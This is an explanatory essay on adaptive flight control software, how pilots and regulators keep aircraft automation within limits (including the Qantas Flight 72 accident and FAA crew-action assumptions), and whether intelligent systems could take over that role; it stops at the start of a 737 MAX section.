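# How pilots keep adaptive automation within limits, and whether intelligent systems can take over that role

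## What is adaptive automation, and why does something have to limit it?

Adaptive automation is software that changes its own parameters or rules during flight in response to what it measures. It is usually a flight controller, the program that turns commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. An ordinary controller uses settings that engineers chose before takeoff, whereas an adaptive controller revises them in flight. If damage to a wing changes how the aircraft rolls, the controller can retune itself to compensate. Researchers have been trying to achieve this since roughly the 1950s.

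The same ability to change makes the software's behaviour hard to predict. Engineers can test the software before a flight, but they can't test every way it may change during one. So something has to keep its behaviour within limits that people judge safe, which engineers call bounding. In civil aviation, a pilot does much of this by monitoring the automation, restricting it or switching it off.

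### Adaptive and nondeterministic

People often use "adaptive" and "nondeterministic" together, but the words mean different things. A system is nondeterministic if nobody can predict its exact response to a given input, because the response depends on chance, timing or past experience. A program that learns nothing can still be nondeterministic because of timing alone. If it runs several threads that share memory, the order in which they reach the memory can vary from run to run, and the output can vary with it.

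An adaptive system, on the other hand, may contain no randomness at all. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), use a strict definition: a system is deterministic if its starting state and the sequence of inputs fix everything it does afterwards. An adaptive controller can meet that definition perfectly. Replay the whole flight, gust by gust, and the second run will match the first. What an engineer cannot do is predict the response from the present input alone, since the settings carry the effect of everything the aircraft has met so far. With a complete log of the flight the controller looks deterministic; with only the current stick position and airspeed it does not. (Wilkinson and colleagues found the pair of words so troublesome that they defined them and then stopped using them.)

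A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which engineers set by training it on examples. It does not have to keep learning after that, although it is easy to assume that it does. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a network that works out the fuel level from sensors in an oddly shaped tank, a job that normally takes a very large look-up table. Its developers trained it on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, checked it against separate data, and then froze the weights. The network does not adapt in flight because it is then a fixed formula, but there are still questions about whether the training data covered everything.

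### What adapts in aircraft now in service

Aircraft automation comes in layers. The lowest stabilises the aircraft by damping oscillations and smoothing its response to the stick. Above that, the autopilot holds an altitude, a heading or a rate of climb. The flight management system sits above the autopilot, works out the route and gives the autopilot its targets.

The lower two layers change their settings in flight, in a limited way. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts, and a gain that works at low speed near the ground is wrong at high speed and altitude. The standard solution is gain scheduling, described in *Control of Flight* (Lavretsky, 2026), a set of slides by a senior Boeing engineer. Engineers cover the flight envelope (the range of speed, height, load and attitude within which the aircraft can fly safely) with a dense set of steady flight conditions.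 They write a simplified model of the aircraft at each condition, design a fixed controller for each, and interpolate between the controllers. In flight, the computer looks up the gains for the current conditions.

Whether that counts as adaptation depends partly on the definition. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) classes it as "open-loop" adaptive control, citing the autopilots of commercial jets as an example. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude it because the computer only picks gains from a list that engineers prepared and never checks whether the new gains worked. Their definition is more useful for questions of safety, because engineers can test a finite list of gains entry by entry. By that definition, as far as the published record shows, adaptive control has not reached any layer of the airliners now in service.

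Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, wrote that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace. Three years later, a NASA paper by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, reported the same for commercial aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues found no use in civil aviation in 2016. In the most recent source, *Adaptive Autopilot Design and Implementation for Cessna Citation X*, published in March 2026, Andrianantara, Ghazi and colleagues still called certification "a significant hurdle" and placed adaptive controllers mainly in unmanned aircraft and simulations. They did not state that no adaptive controller had been certified, but their description suggests that no airliner has one.

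Adaptive controllers have flown on research aircraft. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) flew a self-learning controller on an aircraft in the European category for large aeroplanes. The Advanced Controls Research Lab at the University of Illinois helped to fly another on a Learjet, with the stated aim of gathering evidence for certification. Lavretsky describes Boeing's adaptive add-on as "flight proven". A flight test shows that a controller can fly an aircraft, but regulators require much more before they approve it to carry passengers.

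### A controller with one adjustable number

Many experimental designs use model reference adaptive control (MRAC). Engineers choose a reference model, which is a simulated aircraft with ideal handling, and the controller adjusts its gains until the real aircraft responds like the model. The simplest version that Schaefer and colleagues flew on a NASA F/A-18 had only one adaptive parameter in roll and one in pitch, so an example with a single gain is close enough to a real design to show where the difficulty comes from.

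Let p be the roll rate in degrees per second, r the roll rate that the pilot commands, and u the control input. A prime marks a rate of change. The aircraft obeys

p′ = θp + u

where θ describes how the aircraft's own aerodynamics feed or resist a roll. The controller has no access to θ. The reference model is

pₘ′ = −2pₘ + 2r

which settles smoothly at the commanded rate, with a time constant of half a second. The control is

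u = −kp + 2r

where k is the gain. Putting this into the aircraft's equation gives

p′ = (θ − k)p + 2r

and this matches the reference model exactly when θ − k = −2, that is, when k = θ + 2. For a healthy aircraft with θ = 0 the ideal gain is 2. Suppose damage now makes θ = 1, so that a roll, left to itself, grows. The ideal gain becomes 3. If k stays at 2, the equation reads p′ = −p + 2r, and a command of 10 degrees per second ends in a roll of 20. A controller that was perfect a moment earlier now doubles every command.

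MRAC deals with this by letting the gain move:

k′ = γ(p − pₘ)p

Here γ is the learning rate. The gain rises when the aircraft is rolling faster than the model in the same direction, and falls when it is rolling more slowly. After the damage, p exceeds pₘ, so k starts to rise from 2.

Does the error really die away? The standard proof uses a method that bears the name of the Russian mathematician Lyapunov. The idea is to find a quantity, rather like energy, that can never be negative and never increase. Write e = p − pₘ for the tracking error and d = k − (θ + 2) for the gap between the gain and its ideal value. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives e′ = −2e − dp. As long as θ stays constant, d′ = γep. Now take

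V = e²/2 + d²/(2γ)

and work out how it changes:

V′ = e(−2e − dp) + d(γep)/γ = −2e² − dep + dep = −2e²

The adaptation law has that particular form so that the awkward terms cancel. V can never rise, so the error and the gain both stay bounded. The sum of e² over all future time cannot exceed half the starting value of V, and e cannot change arbitrarily fast if the commands are bounded, so e must shrink to zero.

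The gain gap d does not appear in −2e², so V can stop falling while d is still well away from zero. The gain stops changing once the error is zero, whether or not it has reached the right value.

One case has an exact solution. The damage has just happened (θ = 1, k = 2), and the pilot is flying with wings level and commanding nothing. A gust sets the aircraft rolling at p₀ degrees per second. The roll dies out, and the gain comes to rest at

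k = 1 + √(1 + γp₀²)

With γ = 0.02, a gust of 5 degrees per second leaves the gain at 2.22, and a gust of 20 leaves it at 4. The ideal value is 3, so the gain is wrong in both cases, even though the error has gone to zero as the proof guarantees. If the pilot now commands a roll of 10 degrees per second, the aircraft that met the weaker gust heads towards about 16 degrees per second and the other towards about 7, until further learning corrects them. Their responses differ only because of the earlier gusts, since the software, damage and command are the same.

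The gain reaches its ideal value only if the inputs vary enough to keep exposing the gap, which engineers call persistent excitation. For a single gain, any roll that does not fade away is enough. Controllers with more unknowns need more varied motion, and an airliner in cruise provides very little. Jacklin notes that engineers can deliberately disturb the controls, which improves the learning but worsens the steady flying, or switch the learning off when the error is small. He adds that fixes of this second kind are hard to verify.

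The proof also rests on assumptions that no aircraft fully meets. The damage must leave θ constant, some value of k must be able to restore the ideal response, and the sensors must be free of noise. Most importantly, the loop must have no delay and no unmodelled dynamics, which are effects the equations leave out, such as fuselage bending or actuator lag. In the equations as written, no gain is high enough to make the aircraft unstable. A delay between the measured roll rate and the control surface introduces a limit. Suppose the delay is 0.4 seconds, which is long for a modern aircraft but useful for illustration. With θ = 1, the aircraft is still stable at a gain of 3, but at a gain of 4, the value left after the larger gust, it rocks from side to side with growing amplitude. With no command from the pilot, the adaptation law reduces to k′ = γp², which is never negative, so the rocking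 raises the gain and the higher gain makes the rocking worse.

Jacklin reports that fast learning often produces high-frequency oscillation, especially with noisy sensors. Designers usually have to find a compromise on learning speed through detailed simulation, he reports, because the formulas for the best learning rate are not enough to determine it. Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues tested seven MRAC-based designs on a simulated transport aircraft, partly to measure how sensitive each was to time delay.

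### Why test scripts cannot cover it

Civil certification is based on the premise that engineers can fully specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, as Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) observe in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a Rockwell Collins and SIFT report for NASA. Much of the verification consists of test scripts that apply a series of inputs and check for the expected outputs.

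This is reasonable for a fixed controller. In the example above, with k held at 2 on a healthy aircraft, a disturbance to the roll rate shrinks to almost nothing within a few seconds. What happened a minute ago doesn't affect what happens now, so the result of a test that starts from a standard condition applies to the same manoeuvre at any point in any flight. In an adaptive controller, however, a gust can change the gain k, and that change can last for as long as the aircraft flies straight and level afterwards, which might be an hour. Passing a script with k at 2.22 is therefore no evidence of how the controller would perform on the same script with k at 4.

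An engineer could still test a system with one gain by repeating every script at every plausible value of k. But twenty adjustable numbers with ten values each make 10²⁰ starting points, and at a million simulated runs per second, running each one once would take about three million years. A neural network that learns in flight may have far more than twenty weights. The numbers also keep changing during the test, so even a complete grid of starting points would not cover every case.

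The script's column of expected outputs is also a problem. The main attraction of an adaptive controller is that it might cope with damage nobody listed in advance. Jacklin points out that gain scheduling fails here because the set of possible failures is infinite. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct response to every failure, and he describes the requirements for adaptive controllers as only "notionally known".

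A Lyapunov proof covers every possible history at once, but only for the equations that model the aircraft. Tests can use the real aircraft, but they sample only a small fraction of its possible histories. Engineers will want both, though even together they leave some of the real aircraft's behavior unchecked. Jacklin warns that a controller with enough freedom to rescue a damaged aircraft could, if its software malfunctions, make a healthy one impossible to fly.

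Engineers can limit how far the controller adapts, but a fixed limit can become a hazard in conditions they did not foresee. In the example, engineers who expect θ to lie between 0 and 1 could restrict the gain to between 2 and 3, so that no gust could push it to 4. But if the damage is worse than they planned for and θ = 3.5, the aircraft needs a gain above 3.5 just to stop the roll from growing, and the limit prevents this. Somebody or something therefore has to notice when the limit is no longer suitable. Software can do part of this through run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the controller and hands over to a simpler backup when needed. In today's cockpit, the pilot is the person in a position to notice.

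### The 2014 research agenda

The question of whether machines could take over that role comes from the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), which set out eight high-priority research projects for the United States. NASA had requested the study from the Council, which was part of the US National Academies, the bodies that advise the government on science and engineering. The report is mainly about what it calls increasingly autonomous (IA) systems, which perform more complex tasks for longer periods with less human intervention. These range from today's autopilots to aircraft that need no pilot. The committee that wrote the report expected many of the more autonomous systems to be adaptive, nondeterministic or both.

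One of the eight projects was to find ways to "characterize and bound" the behaviour of such systems over their whole life. The committee judged it to be among the four most urgent and most difficult. The project had four tasks. The first was to develop mathematical models of adaptive processes in both humans and machines, because the usual linear models with simple bell-curve uncertainty miss too much. The second was to develop criteria for stability, robustness and resilience that suit these systems. The third was to find methods beyond input-output testing, because the committee believed that even rapidly growing computing power could not keep up with the exponential growth in possible behaviours. The fourth was to determine what roles humans play in limiting these systems and how IA systems can take over those roles.

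According to the National Research Council committee, people monitor automated systems, limit what they do, and compensate for their weaknesses, which makes the whole more robust to unforeseen events. As IA systems take over more of what people used to do, the committee saw a growing need for autonomous monitoring and other safeguards. It therefore called for identifying the human roles and learning how to transfer them "effectively and safely".

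For a related project on flying without continuous human oversight, the committee listed functions that people now perform and a machine would have to take over, including monitoring performance, detecting faults and deciding what to do when plans fail. Handovers to the crew can already go badly. When something on board degrades or fails, current autopilots may simply disengage, suddenly leaving the crew with a workload and demands on their skill and judgement that the committee considered beyond reasonable levels.

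In its opening chapter, the National Research Council argues that the human role becomes more important as systems become more autonomous, because people must design, test, deploy and monitor them properly. It adds that even a fully automatic system depends on people to define the limits of its authority. This can be reconciled with the previous position if "limiting" covers two jobs. People on the ground decide in advance what a system may do, while somebody in the air holds it to those limits and copes when they turn out to be wrong. Only the work in the air could be transferred to an intelligent system, and the example with θ = 3.5 suggests that coping with wrong limits will be the hardest part to automate.

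The task is also worded as though IA systems can take over the roles and only the method is in question, but a research agenda is not evidence that they can. The committee's co-chair was more guarded the following January. In *Testimony of Dr. John K. Lauber*, Lauber (2015) told the US House of Representatives that increasingly autonomous capabilities would be acceptable in air transport only if they preserved or improved its present level of safety. That level is very high, and pilots are part of the system that produces it.

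## What do pilots do now to keep automation within limits?

No airliner in service is known to use an adaptive controller, so pilots have no routine experience of restraining one. They do have extensive experience with ordinary automation, such as autopilots, automatic throttles and flight control computers. Any system that takes over the pilot's role will have to reproduce how pilots manage these systems.

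*On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System*, a NASA paper by Morris and Young, describes the traditional arrangement as delegation. The pilot is the final authority for the flight, may delegate some of that authority to a machine, and must take corrective steps if the machine malfunctions. In practice, this involves at least seven different actions.

### Seven acts

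| Act | Information the pilot needs | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to engage a system | Whether the system and its sensors are working | Freedom to refuse it, which airline policy may narrow | Usually minutes, if someone can fly by hand meanwhile |
| Choosing its mode and targets | What each mode controls and what it leaves free | The control panel, within the air traffic clearance | Seconds to minutes |
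| Restricting where and how long it runs | Height, position and the airline's rules | The power to end a mode early | Foreseeable, so the crew can plan for it |
| Checking its output | A second source with its own sensors | Access to the second display | A few seconds, over and over |
| Noticing that it is wrong | An expectation of what the aircraft should be doing | None | Seconds near the ground, often longer in cruise |
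| Overriding or disconnecting it | Which device is at fault and which control stops it | A control that still works when the device misbehaves | Sometimes under two seconds |
| Flying on without it | Trustworthy speed, height and attitude | Manual control of the aircraft | The rest of the flight |

An Airbus A330 has two autopilots. If one disconnects, the pilot can engage the other, but must first judge whether the same fault could affect both.

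Choosing a mode can matter as much as engaging the system. In *Top-Level Automation*, Rosenkrans (2012) reports an example that Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot, gave to a pilots' safety forum. If both engines of a Boeing 787 fail, the pilot selects one mode to manage the descent and another to hold the heading. The autopilot then keeps flying on power from a small emergency turbine in the airstream during attempts to relight the engines.

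Some modes are safe only during some parts of a flight. In an "open descent", the engines idle and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, without controlling the rate of descent. This is efficient from cruising height but dangerous close to the ground. Rosenkrans mentions two A330 operators, one that prohibits the mode below 1,000 feet and one that prohibits it below 500 feet.

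Pilots can check a reading only against an independent source, because a fault in a shared source can make both readings wrong. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the A330 provides independent sources. Three identical units measure speed, height, attitude and other quantities, each with largely separate sensors. Unit 1 normally supplies the captain's displays and unit 2 the first officer's, and the aircraft also has a set of standby instruments.

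To notice a fault, pilots also need some idea of what to expect when the system is working correctly. Carriker wanted pilots to practise hand flying partly so that they know the usual pitch attitudes. A pilot who knows how high the nose sits in level cruise can roughly check the airspeed reading without a computer.

Pilots can override a system by moving the controls against it while it still runs, or they can disconnect it. They can normally disconnect an autopilot at once with a button on the stick. For a fault deeper in the aircraft, they may have to diagnose the problem correctly and then use the right switch on the overhead panel. The pilots then have to fly the aircraft themselves. One member of the forum's audience complained that the industry expects crews to meet any malfunction with manual skill, yet normally requires them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before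 landing.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth with 315 people on board. At 12:40:26 local time, air data inertial reference unit 1 began sending intermittent false values, or spikes. It flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, but sent the false air data, such as airspeed, as valid.

Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the captain, Kevin Sullivan, took manual control. Caution messages appeared, along with stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was not close to either condition. The airspeed and altitude on Sullivan's display fluctuated while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so he flew by those. He engaged the second autopilot and disconnected it after 15 seconds, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required.

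Within two minutes, the pilot had noticed the bad data, checked it against independent sources, tried another autopilot, disconnected it and flown on by hand. The danger came from a different function, which no pilot had engaged.

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, grows too large. In the A330's normal state, called "normal law", the flight control computers prevent this by pushing the nose down when the angle gets too high. They also limit speed, bank and load. Morris and Young expect a future "automation-centered" age in which machines hold authority by design, whether or not a pilot delegates it. The A330's protections have held a little of this authority since the early 1990s.

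To find the angle of attack, the computers had three sensors. The common technique is to use the middle one of three readings, but sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right of the fuselage and sensor 1 on the left. If the aircraft slipped sideways, the pair on the right could agree on a wrong value and outvote a better one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and kept all three readings for cross-checking, by these rules:

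1. If sensor 1 or 2 strays too far from the middle reading, ignore the current readings and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a reading stays out of line for more than one second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds end, accept the current average once, without the usual limit on how fast the value can change.

A single short spike does no harm, since it comes and goes while the computers are using the stored value. The third rule leaves a gap, because a second spike present when the 1.2 seconds run out goes straight into the calculation. Airbus simulated the event with a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3, which average to about 26. The computers reacted as they would to an imminent stall. Two functions together commanded 10 degrees of elevator, 4 from the stall protection and 6 from a correction for the aircraft's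 tendency to pitch up at high speed.

(A larger error would have done less harm. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have left normal law and the stall protection would have switched off. With the true reading at 2.3, that needed a spike above 57.7 degrees.)

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. Sullivan immediately pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

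Sullivan later told AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, that he had pulled the stick almost to its stop, found himself "basically a passenger", and let go. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* adds that he then made small nose-up inputs until the aircraft responded. Holding the stick hard back when control returned could have thrown people about a second time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau noted that risk and judged his inputs prompt and of the right size.

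A second, milder pitch-down followed at 12:45:08. This time the computers' fault detection switched them from normal law to "alternate law", which lacks that kind of stall protection. The crew saw that the automatic trim had failed, so they believed the aircraft was in a different, more basic state. They had good reason to expect further pitch-downs.

The pilots could disconnect the autopilots and the automatic throttle, trim the aircraft with hand wheels, and switch off individual computers and sensor units. They could not use the stick to cancel the protection's command while it lasted. According to the Bureau, the only crew action that would have prevented the first pitch-down was pressing the OFF button for the air data half of unit 1. Sullivan had the authority to press it and two minutes to do so. But the panel showed a fault only in the inertial half, no message or procedure pointed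 to the other half, and nothing he knew about the aircraft suggested that bad air data could make it dive. The Bureau did not think it reasonable to expect the crew to find that button in time.

The crew diverted to Learmonth, a nearby airfield on the coast of Western Australia. Sullivan flew by hand on the standby instruments, with the automatic throttle off in case false data reached the engine controls. The second officer regulated the cabin pressure manually. Faults in the satellite navigation equipment kept the crew from loading the approach they wanted, so they planned a visual one. Sullivan descended in wide left turns, going cautiously in case the nose dropped again. The crew checked the flight controls while still above 10,000 feet. They landed at 13:32, fifty minutes after the first upset, expecting to brake manually because the automatic brakes also had a fault.

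The crew's prompt response helped keep the height loss small, and their caution reduced the harm another pitch-down could have done. But the computers' own logic, rather than the crew, ended the stall protection's authority. The Bureau also thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft, partly because the protections had less effect, or none, near the ground.

The software did not adapt either. Its rules were fixed, and it carried over only a stored value that lasted 1.2 seconds, far less than an adaptive controller carries over. Even so, design reviews, simulation and flight testing failed to reveal the flaw, and the Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours.

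### Limits set in advance and limits imposed in the moment

The same type of unit failed in the same way on two other flights. In September 2006, on the same aircraft, the crew switched off the unit's air data half after 30 minutes, once they saw its fault light come on intermittently. In December 2008, on another Qantas A330, the crew switched it off after 28 seconds. By then Airbus had issued a procedure for the failure. The switch was in the same place and the pilots had no more authority than before, but engineers on the ground had already diagnosed the problem for them.

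When people set limits in advance, they can argue about them, test them in a simulator and consult the manufacturer. The crew then only has to recognise the situation. Procedures are the most obvious way to set such limits. Another is a minimum equipment list, which states which items may be out of order when an aircraft departs, and under what conditions. An airline may therefore decide before the flight that a faulty autopilot rules out certain kinds of landing. Training is also part of this preparation, because it determines which situations a pilot will recognise. David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher on complex systems, told the forum that he and others had recommended in the mid-1990s that pilots practise cascades of linked failures, and that the industry had still not taken the problem seriously.

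Setting such limits takes a good deal of judgement. The two airlines with different floors for the open descent flew the same type of aircraft, so physics alone cannot explain the difference. Helena Reidemar, the pilots' association's director of human factors, attributed it to company culture. She also complained that manufacturers' automation philosophies deal with design and give little guidance on training, procedures or who does what in the cockpit. Airlines provide that guidance themselves, traditionally by telling crews to use the most automation available for the phase of flight.

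A rule written in advance can also cover only situations that someone anticipated. Nobody had anticipated spikes 1.2 seconds apart before October 2008, so the crew of Flight 72 had to work out their own limits: no autopilot, no automatic throttle, a gentle descent, and everyone strapped in. This was slower than following a procedure, and they never found the button. The stall protection was itself a limit that engineers had set in advance to stop pilots from flying too slowly or pulling too hard. On this flight, the pilots had to cope with it acting on wrong information.

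### The people on the ground

Pilots share this work. Dispatchers plan the route and the fuel before departure, and so help decide what weather and terrain the automation will meet. Maintainers decide whether a machine that has misbehaved should fly again. After the 2006 flight, maintenance staff realigned the faulty unit, ran a system test and found nothing wrong. It was the same unit that failed on Flight 72 two years later. The Bureau considered the decision reasonable, since single faults in equipment with backups are common and this one had not affected the flight path. It did point out that airline records generally showed the aircraft and the type of equipment but not the individual unit, which makes a slow pattern hard to see. (Better records would not have prevented this accident, in its view.)

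Ground staff can also help during a flight, though with a narrower view. Sullivan's crew called the airline's maintenance centre in Sydney, which could read the aircraft's fault messages as they arrived. At 13:10 the staff there told the crew that the messages seemed to have unit 1 in common. They had identified the right unit, but they had conflicting information and recommended no action. Later they suggested switching off one of the flight control computers. The crew did so at 13:20, but it had no effect on the warnings.

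Air traffic controllers limit automation every day by assigning heights and routes. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly explain why a machine may need such limits even when its behaviour is otherwise safe. Either side of an empty road is safe to drive on, but everyone keeps to one side so that others can predict where they will be. Similarly, an aircraft that left its assigned height for a better one would be a hazard to everyone who expected it elsewhere. In an emergency, controllers instead remove limits, as when they cleared Flight 72 to descend and fly directly to Learmonth.

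### Keeping the automation going

Pilots also spend much of their effort helping automation work where it would otherwise fail. The National Research Council mentions this alongside limiting automation, and the two are hard to separate in practice. After the second pitch-down on Flight 72, most of the electronic flight control system still worked, but the automatic trim did not. The message telling pilots to trim by hand did not appear, because at that time it came up only in direct law, the system's most basic state. Sullivan noticed the problem anyway and used the trim wheel, which let him keep using the rest of the system.

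Woods describes people in air transport as a hidden source of resilience. He argues that automation makes a system of many connected parts look simple, so the crew's contribution becomes visible only when something breaks. Alexander and colleagues write that following procedures in real conditions takes considerable interpretation and judgement. If that is right, a written list of the pilot's duties will understate what the pilot does. The crew's ability to improvise together may be the hardest part to write down.

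This second job can interfere with the first. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Unstable approach* (2010) describes an incident involving a Bombardier Dash 8 approaching Sydney in December 2008. The autopilot captured the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the path down to the runway, and commanded a descent. The crew then made several configuration changes to try to continue the approach, which destabilised the aircraft and reduced its performance. A crew in that position can also abandon the approach and try again. Part of a pilot's skill is knowing when to stop helping, and it isn't obvious what a machine could measure to determine this.

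### Is the pilot part of the system?

Safety engineers begin an analysis by drawing a boundary. They examine what is inside it in detail and use a simplified model of the environment outside it. Alexander and colleagues describe a long-running dispute about whether the operator belongs inside the boundary.

One reason to leave the operator out of a safety analysis is to see how safe the machine is by itself. Alexander and colleagues recommend starting an analysis without any feature that exists purely for safety, including a person who is there only to step in. Airbus did something close to this after Flight 72, when it simulated a false pitch-down just above 500 feet at typical approach speeds. The aircraft lost less than 100 feet when the crew did not respond, and much less when they did. Comparing the two results separates the pilot's contribution from the machine's, but only for one failure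 in one phase of flight.

Problems arise when engineers leave the pilot out of the analysis but still rely on the pilot. Alexander and colleagues warn against claiming that the operator will prevent every hazard. Such a claim needs evidence that the operator can do so reliably, and they observe that discussions of autonomous systems often neglect this. An analysis that leaves out the pilot also misses how the automation affects the pilot. On Flight 72, false stall and overspeed warnings continued until the end of the flight, seriously distracting the crew, who could not silence them. The Bureau concluded that the constantly changing messages added to the crew's workload and made them less willing to trust the aircraft's systems.

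Counting the pilot as part of the system makes such effects visible, but it tempts engineers to treat the pilot as another component that follows procedures with a certain error rate, which ignores the judgement that following a procedure requires. As a practical compromise, Alexander and colleagues define "the system" as the machine and one responsible operator, and use expected scenarios to define what the pair must cope with. This suits law and politics, where people generally want one person in charge. Alexander and colleagues admit that it also encourages people to look for one person to blame. For Flight 72, it would also leave out the technicians who returned the unit to service and the engineers who later wrote the 28-second procedure.

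The most complete option is to model everyone, with their responsibilities and constraints, as a single system. Alexander and colleagues prefer this in principle, but they found few methods that a beginner could learn and few engineers with a wide enough range of skills. They also don't claim that it would settle every question about people. They write that pilots have highly interactive jobs and so avoid the problem faced by operators in nuclear and chemical plants, who watch quietly for hours and then have to intervene without warning. But the complaint at the pilots' forum about automation that runs from just after takeoff until just before landing suggests that airline pilots may share this problem more than Alexander and colleagues recognize.

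If an analysis leaves the pilot outside the system boundary, it will look the same after software takes over the pilot's role. People planning that change won't see from the analysis that somebody used to compare the two displays or notice that the trim had stopped.

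## How far do safety rules rely on the pilot, and does the pilot deliver?

When regulators approve a large aeroplane, they assume that a competent crew will notice certain faults and deal with them. This lets manufacturers build systems that would otherwise need more backups. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a Honeywell and SRI report for NASA, describes current safety assurance as relying on a predictable transfer of authority from the automation to a person. Software that took over the pilot's role would have to notice and deal with such faults as well as regulators assume a crew does.

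### How the crew enters the analysis

In the United States, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Its current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and applies to manufacturers seeking new certificates. The manufacturer lists how each system can fail, judges how bad the effects would be, and shows that the worse failures are rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, gives approximate limits on how likely failures may be.

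| Class of failure | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on the crew | Highest average rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin | Too much work to perform reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacity | 1 in a billion |

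A catastrophic failure must meet a further condition: no single fault may cause it, however rare that fault is.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. British officials in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all system failures. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have had a good record, but it warns that meeting the number is not enough by itself and that the number is not a target for the accident rate.

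The manufacturer may put a failure in a less severe class of the table if the pilots can recognise it and limit its effects. First, it has to verify that the warning will appear when it should, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The action must not need exceptional skill or strength. The FAA adds that manufacturers should not rely on crew action in place of proper design, and asks them to consider what would happen if the crew acted late or did nothing. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the 1988 guidance that the new text replaced, already called for failure warnings and the means for the crew to correct the problem.

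Other rules rely on the pilot more explicitly. Under the 2024 rule, probable malfunctions of the flight controls must be "capable of being readily counteracted by the pilot". The autopilot rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, forbids hazardous loads and deviations from the flight path even during a malfunction, but "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time".

To judge what is reasonable, certification test pilots conventionally wait three seconds after recognising a fault in cruise before they start to recover. On approach, when a pilot should be more alert, they wait one second. These delays don't include the time taken to recognise the fault, and some faults are much harder to recognise than others. The FAA's autopilot guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), distinguishes a "hardover", in which a control goes rapidly to its full travel, from a "slowover", in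 which it drifts away from the correct position. With a slowover, the main worries are late recognition and the effect on the flight path. An adaptive controller whose gain crept to a bad value during a quiet cruise would probably look more like a slowover.

### What the assumption is worth

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real aircraft. Suppose a system malfunctions once in 100,000 flight hours, and each malfunction destroys the aircraft unless the pilot corrects it. If pilots fail to do so once in 100 times, the rate of loss per hour is

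1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

which is a hundred times too high for a catastrophic failure. To meet the target of one in a billion, pilots could fail only once in 10,000 times.

The FAA does not give credit for numbers like these and writes that numerical assessments of crew error are "not currently considered feasible". Instead, specialists and pilots make a qualitative judgement of whether the crew would recognise the fault and have time to deal with it, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. If they decide it would, the analysis treats the crew as certain to take the correct action.

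But the choice of class still implies a failure rate for pilots. If the experts conclude that pilots will handle the malfunction in the example with no worse effect than a significant increase in workload, it is classed as a major failure and may happen once in 100,000 hours. Without the pilot, it would be classed as catastrophic and limited to once in a billion hours, which is 10,000 times stricter. That stricter target still holds only if pilots fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though nobody has to claim that they do. Changing the class also lifts the ban on single faults, so a designer may be able to rely on one sensor where two or three would otherwise have been necessary.

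The FAA understandably doesn't ask for proof of such a figure. To be 95% confident that pilots fail less than once in 10,000 times, researchers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A given fault can properly surprise a pilot only once, so the trials would also require about 30,000 pilots.

An average failure rate can also be misleading. Suppose pilots fail once in 1,000 times when a malfunction is plain, and once in 10 when it also sets off confusing alarms. If one malfunction in eleven is confusing, the average is one failure in 100, but ten of every eleven failures occur in the confusing cases. Testing almost only plain malfunctions would make pilots look nearly ten times more reliable than they are.

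### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a confusing malfunction. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, their casings produce lift, which made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

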